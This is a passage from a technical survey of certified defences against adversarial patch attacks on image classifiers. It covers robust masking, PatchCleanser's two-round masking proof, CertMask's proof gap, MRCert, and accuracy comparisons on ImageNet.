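For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with α = 1.1, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 59.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 73.3%. The test was demanding because the patch was optimised against the defended network, but it used universal patches, which have to work on any image. In a separate test with α = 1, accuracy was 58.3% under a universal patch and 50.6% when the patch was fitted to a single image, as the formal definition of the attack allows.

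The threshold is a strange choice by the standards of robust statistics, because it depends on a mean. If an attacker stretches one of 49 vectors from length 1 to length 1,000, the average length rises to about 21. With α = 1, clipping then leaves the stretched vector about 21 times as long as the others. Stretching it further would raise the threshold without limit, whereas a threshold based on the median length would stay at 1. Clipping in the earlier layers makes such lengths hard to produce, which may be why the defence works as well as it does. A median threshold still wouldn't give ResNet-50 a certificate, because one pixel can influence all 49 of its final features.

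*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) searches the image itself for outliers. It cuts the image into overlapping chunks about 50 pixels wide and measures each chunk's statistical dependence on its neighbours, which tends to be unusual where there is a patch. It then picks out the most anomalous chunks with an isolation forest, a standard method that splits the data repeatedly and flags the items that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. Finally, it replaces the flagged chunks with simplified versions that keep 85% to 90% of the information. *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) works similarly but fills each suspicious segment with its average colour.

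PatchBlock raised a vision transformer's accuracy against the patch of Brown and colleagues from 0% to 77.9%, close to its clean accuracy of 83.9%. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.7%. The defence needs no retraining and takes about a third of a second per image on a small device's ordinary processor. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concede that attackers who adapt to the defence may reduce its robustness.

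Measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the attacker takes the defence into account when optimising the patch. In their comparison with other defences, Local Gradient Smoothing has 53.9% accuracy on ResNet-50 under the patch of Brown and colleagues. Yu and colleagues measured 1.0% for the same defence and network when they optimised the patch to account for the smoothing. The patches may have differed in size, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

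An attacker who knows the detector can look for a patch that changes the label without appearing anomalous, and a high detection rate on published patches doesn't prove that no such patch exists. A proof of robustness needs a limit on the effect of an undetected patch. Voting and clipping limit the effect of every patch, so they don't need a detector.

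## Masking every possible patch position

A defender who cannot recognise a patch can still remove it by masking every place where it might be. A 32 by 32 pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, and a few dozen larger masks are enough to cover them all. This does not work against a sparse attacker, who has far too many sets of pixels to choose from.

### What a square costs in the Gaussian model

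The model of two classes with independent normal pixels shows how much it helps to restrict the attacker to a square. In that model, changing about 90 freely chosen pixels of a 224-by-224 image removes all the evidence. The score for an image is the sum of its pixels, with evidence for the right class counted as positive, divided by 224. It has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The label is wrong when the score is negative, which happens for 15.9% of images. A square of 1,024 pixels contributes 0.02 to the score on average. If the defender knows in advance which square is corrupt and ignores it, the error rises to 16.1%.

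That figure assumes that the patch's position is independent of the image. A square's contribution has a standard deviation of 1/7, much larger than its mean, so an attacker who sees the image can look for a square that strongly favours the right class. If the attacker must pick one of the 49 tiles in a 7-by-7 grid, the tile that most favours the right class contributes about 0.34 on average. Even if the defender learns which tile is corrupt and adds up the rest, the error is about 25%.

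A defender who doesn't know which tile the attacker replaced also has to deal with false evidence from it. The defender can limit each tile's contribution to between −0.3 and 0.3, which hardly affects clean images. The attacker can then replace the best tile with one that contributes −0.3. Such a tile doesn't look suspicious, since nearly half of clean images contain one at least that unfavourable. The error is then about 35%, although a better rule might reduce it.

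| What the attacker controls | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.9% |
| A fixed square that the defender knows | 16.1% |
| The best of 49 tiles, which the defender knows | about 25% |
| The best of 49 tiles, unknown to the defender, with clipping | about 35% |
| About 90 pixels anywhere | 50% |

The attacker's gain from choosing a position grows very slowly with the number of positions. The largest of N normal variables with mean zero is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, whether or not the variables are independent. With 37,249 squares to choose from, the best square therefore contributes at most 0.68 on average. By contrast, the 1,024 individual pixels most favourable to the right class contribute about 11, many times the score of a typical image.

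### Removing the strongest window

*PatchGuard* (Xiang et al.) applies this idea to local features with an aggregation rule called robust masking. When features have small receptive fields, a patch can affect only a small window of the feature grid. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the window is 6 by 6 features and has 441 possible positions. For each class, robust masking sets negative scores to zero, removes the window with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the remaining evidence. The classifier predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

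To bound a wrong class, let t be its evidence outside the window that the patch affects, and let e be the evidence that the attacker puts inside. If the rule removes a window with evidence e′, the class keeps t + e − e′. The lemma in *PatchGuard* distinguishes four cases:

1. The rule removes exactly the patch's window. Then e′ = e, and t remains.
2. The rule removes a window elsewhere. It chose that window for having the most evidence, so e′ is at least e, and at most t remains.
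3. The rule removes a window that partly overlaps the patch's. The same comparison applies, and again at most t remains.
4. The rule removes nothing. This can happen in a variant that removes a window only if it holds more than a share T of the class's evidence. The attacker can then add up to tT/(1 − T) without triggering the removal, so at most t/(1 − T) remains.

The default is T = 0, which removes a window from every class on every image. Xiang and colleagues found that this lowers clean accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, with a 2% patch, it gave 95.0% clean and 86.7% certified accuracy, compared with 95.5% and 38.7% for T = 0.6.

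The attacker can reduce the right class's evidence in the patch's window to zero, and the rule then removes that class's strongest remaining window. An image is certified if, for every patch position, the right class's remaining evidence exceeds the upper bound for every wrong class.

Suppose that six parts in a row give "dog" 3, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4 and give "toaster" 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1, and that a patch can reach two neighbouring parts. If the attacker adds a huge amount of evidence for "toaster" in the third and fourth parts, the rule removes both, leaving 4. If the attacker instead puts 1.5 in each, the total is 7, and the rule removes the fourth and fifth parts, which hold 3.5, leaving 3.5. If the patch also erases the evidence for "dog" in the third and fourth parts, "dog" loses 9, then another 9 when the rule removes its strongest window, leaving 7. Over all five positions of the patch,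 "toaster" never gets more than 4 and "dog" never gets less than 7, so the patch cannot change the label from "dog" to "toaster".

Robust masking is a kind of trimming, like the truncated sum of Delgosha and colleagues, except that the discarded values must be adjacent to one another. The proof holds for any distribution of the evidence.

### How much the position is worth

For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, robust masking with BagNet-17 has 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy, while Clipped BagNet has 7.1% certified accuracy. Most of this gap comes from training. Xiang and colleagues masked the correct class's strongest window during training, and without this the certified accuracy was only 13.3%.

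A fairer test of spatial information is to apply robust masking and voting to the same network, the one that classifies vertical bands. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, robust masking certifies 15.7% of images and voting 14.0%. Xiang and colleagues say the difference arises mainly because the voting certificate doesn't use the positions of the votes. But robust masking also differs from voting in adding up the network's confidences instead of counting labels. When both count labels, robust masking certifies 79.4% of images on ImageNette and voting 79.1%, so using position seems to help very little here.

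Metzen and Yatsura gained more from this, adding four percentage points on ImageNet by using the positions of the votes in the proof, without changing the network or the vote. Unlike their method, robust masking also discards some of the best evidence for the right class.

### Two rounds of masks

All these methods depend on small receptive fields, which limit clean accuracy. *PatchCleanser* masks the pixels themselves, so it works with any classifier. It needs a set of masks in which at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is.

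If masks of width m start s pixels apart along one axis, at least one of them fully covers any patch of width up to m − s + 1. For 32-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, six 64-pixel masks per axis are enough, starting 33 pixels apart, with the last one moved back to fit. Combining both axes gives 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

In the first round, the network classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it examines each mask whose label differs from the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, the defence returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the defence returns the most common label from the first round.

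The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may consist of the same mask twice, so this includes single masks, and there are 666 combinations to check. Suppose the condition holds and an attacker adds a patch. Let M be a mask that covers the patch. Any picture masked with M is the same as it would have been without the attack, so its label is right, with or without a second mask. The defence can return a label in three ways:

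1. All first-round labels agree. The label under M is among them and is right, so the common label is right.
2. A minority label passes the second round. One of the second masks was M, and with M in place the label is right. Since the label never changed, it was right from the start.
3. No minority label passes, and the defence returns the most common one. If that were wrong, M would have given a minority label. That label would have passed the second round, because every second mask leaves it right, and the defence would already have returned it.

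The proof needs only a covering mask and agreement among masked predictions, not a breakdown point. Even a rule with the highest possible breakdown point would not be enough. For about 95% of patch positions, exactly one of the 36 masks covers the whole patch, so the attacker may control the other 35 first-round labels. A majority vote tolerates at most 17 wrong labels out of 36. PatchCleanser can tolerate 35 because it can test a suspicious label by classifying more masked images, instead of treating the labels as a fixed sample.

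### Accuracy, speed and training

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without a defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image is 62.1%. In a test on 1,000 images, it classified 77.2% correctly under a weak attack and 69.9% under a stronger one, while 63.6% had a certificate. Its accuracy against the worst possible patch on those images is therefore between 63.6% and 69.9%.

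A single wrong label among the 666 masked images prevents a certificate, so the network must classify images accurately even when pixels are missing. Training on images with two randomly placed masks raised a ResNet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0%. Saxena and colleagues found a larger effect on traffic signs. Training on masked signs raised the certified accuracy of a wide convolutional network, which they tested alongside the ResNet-50, from 1.7% to 53.5%.

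The defence's extra predictions increase the transformer's time per image from about 17 milliseconds to about 670. Using four masks instead of 36 reduces this to 79 milliseconds, but each mask must then be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. Certified accuracy falls to 44.3%, while clean accuracy is still 82.7%.

The number of predictions can also grow sharply under attack, because every minority label requires its own second round. An appendix to *PatchCleanser* gives a variant that avoids this by comparing masks in pairs. When two masks give different labels, the network classifies the image with both masks in place, and the defence discards a mask whose label differs from the result. A mask that covers the patch is never discarded, because its label stays correct when any other mask is added. The variant needs at most 35 of these two-mask predictions after the first 36 predictions.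 The certificate is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

PatchCURE saves time in a different way, by masking the features at an intermediate layer so that the earlier layers need to run only once. However, these earlier layers must have small receptive fields.

The table compares defences on ImageNet against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. MSGreedyCutout better prepares a vision transformer for masking by training it with particularly damaging masks. MRCert is a masking defence that can also certify images that already contain a patch.

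| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust masking with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |

The last row comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports higher figures for its own defence, with 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy. The proof of the certified figure has a gap, so 64.9% is the highest certified accuracy here with a complete proof.

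### A single round of masks

CertMask uses only one round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch position k times, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all the masked images get the same label, CertMask returns it. Otherwise, it returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if there is none. The idea is that exactly k masks remove the patch and restore the right label, while the attacker controls the labels from the other masks.

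Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this rule returns the right label. By their formula, the ImageNet configuration uses 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the network answers "dog" under the six masks that cover the patch and under a seventh that hides only enough of the patch to weaken it, and answers "toaster" under the other 1,169. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule wrongly returns "toaster", even if the network labels the clean photograph correctly under every mask.

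Counting the labels differently wouldn't solve the problem. Under the coverage theorems, six labels of "dog", six of "toaster" and 1,164 of "cat" could come from a patched photograph of either a dog or a toaster. The problem resembles Davies and Gather's two identical clusters, where nothing in the data indicates which is genuine. PatchCleanser resolves it with a second round of masking.

The single round used by Lyu and colleagues takes 1,176 predictions, more than the 666 that PatchCleanser needs with 36 masks, even if it tries every pair. Lyu and colleagues present the single round as a large saving because the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The number of predictions in the pairwise contests also grows in proportion to the number of masks, and that method has a complete proof.

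### Raising an alarm instead

One round of masking is enough if the defender only needs to detect an attack. The detector classifies the image without a mask and under each mask, and raises an alarm if any masked label differs from the unmasked one. Suppose the network labels the clean photograph correctly under each mask. If a patch makes the unmasked label wrong, the mask that covers it still gives the correct label, so the labels differ and the detector raises an alarm.

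This requires 36 correct masked labels instead of 666, so certificates are easier to obtain. In *PatchCleanser*'s experiments, a detector called Minority Reports reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. CertMask's 75.5% is close, possibly because it also reflects how often the network is right under single masks.

Detection is a weaker guarantee because an attacker can set off the alarm on every image and leave the system without any labels. False alarms on clean images are another drawback. At settings that gave about 84% clean accuracy, Minority Reports had a certified accuracy of about 60%, similar to PatchCleanser's, but PatchCleanser always returns a label.

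### Images that may already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels, but a deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert so that the system's owner can tell whether to trust the label for a particular image.

Their argument relies on the fact that if an attacker patches a clean image by changing a single square, changing that square back restores the clean image. So if a defence can prove that its label for the image it received would stay the same under any change to one square, the clean image must have that label too.

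PatchCURE cannot give this proof for a successful attack. Without a known true label, it has to compare the masked labels with the unmasked one. If the original photograph had a certificate, the mask that covers the patch restores the original label. The attacker has changed the unmasked label, so the two differ and the test always fails.

MRCert has to allow for two patches, because changing one more square of an attacked image can leave it with two corrupt regions. It certifies an attacked image if some mask gives a label that no three further masks can change. It certifies a clean image if no three masks can change the label of the unmasked image. If no four masks can change a clean image's label, MRCert will also certify every version of that image with one patch.

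Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each covering about 0.5% of the image. MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% of the patched images that the undefended network misclassified, while PatchCURE did so for none. Before any attack, 38.7% of test images met the four-mask condition for patches of this size, and 15.6% met it for patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

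MRCert's drawback is a lower certified accuracy in the usual sense, 39.5% against PatchCURE's 53.4% for 32-pixel patches. Its certificate guarantees only that the label is the one the defence would have given the clean image, and that label may be wrong.

### Larger patches and other shapes

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and the proof fails if a patch exceeds it. With pixel columns numbered from 0, the first 64-pixel mask covers columns 0 to 63, and the next one starts at column 33. If a 33-pixel-wide patch starts at column 32, the first mask misses its last column and the second misses its first. No mask removes the whole patch, so the certificate no longer applies, although the attack may still fail.

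A defender can safely overestimate the patch size, but certified accuracy falls as the assumed size grows. With 36 masks and a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images against patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Against patches of 112 by 112 pixels, which cover a quarter of the image, it certifies 20.5%, with clean accuracy above 80%.

Masks for square patches also don't cover long, thin ones. *PatchCleanser* protects against every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels by using six shapes, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, so that any such rectangle fits inside at least one of them. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1% squares alone.

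### Several patches

Against two patches, PatchCleanser must use every pair of masks in each round, and it certifies an image only if the classifier gives the right label under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, the number of combinations rises from 666 for one patch to 82,251 for two. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square, although the attacker controls about the same number of pixels.

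Pairs of larger patches are much harder to certify against. The four-mask condition in MRCert is the same as PatchCURE's condition for two patches, and only 15.6% of ImageNet images met it for 32-pixel squares. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no images against two squares of 48 by 48 pixels.

Each additional patch multiplies the number of possible placements. In the limit of many one-pixel patches, the attack is sparse and the defence loses the advantage of contiguity. For robust masking, Xiang and colleagues suggest removing the strongest individual features instead of the strongest window, which works however the patches are arranged. This is ordinary trimming of the largest values. It keeps the same upper bound for wrong classes, but the right class can lose more evidence. In the six-part example, if the patch reaches the first two parts, the remaining evidence for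 "dog" is 9 when the rule must remove two neighbouring parts and 8 when it may remove any two.

### Objects that a mask can hide

A patch can cover a small object completely, so the classifier has to infer the label from the surroundings. In some cases no defence can succeed. Suppose two photographs show the same lawn, one with a distant dog and the other with a distant cat in its place. If they differ only inside a 32-by-32-pixel square, an attacker can turn either photograph into the other with a patch of that size, so no classifier can be certifiably correct on both.

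Masking defences also fail on some larger objects, because the masks are bigger than the patch. Two masks of 64 by 64 pixels can hide 16% of the image, while the patch hides 2%. Using more masks per axis would allow each mask to be smaller, but would require more predictions.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is generally higher for images with larger objects. It also varies greatly between classes. It is 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs, and 4% for screens and the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed.
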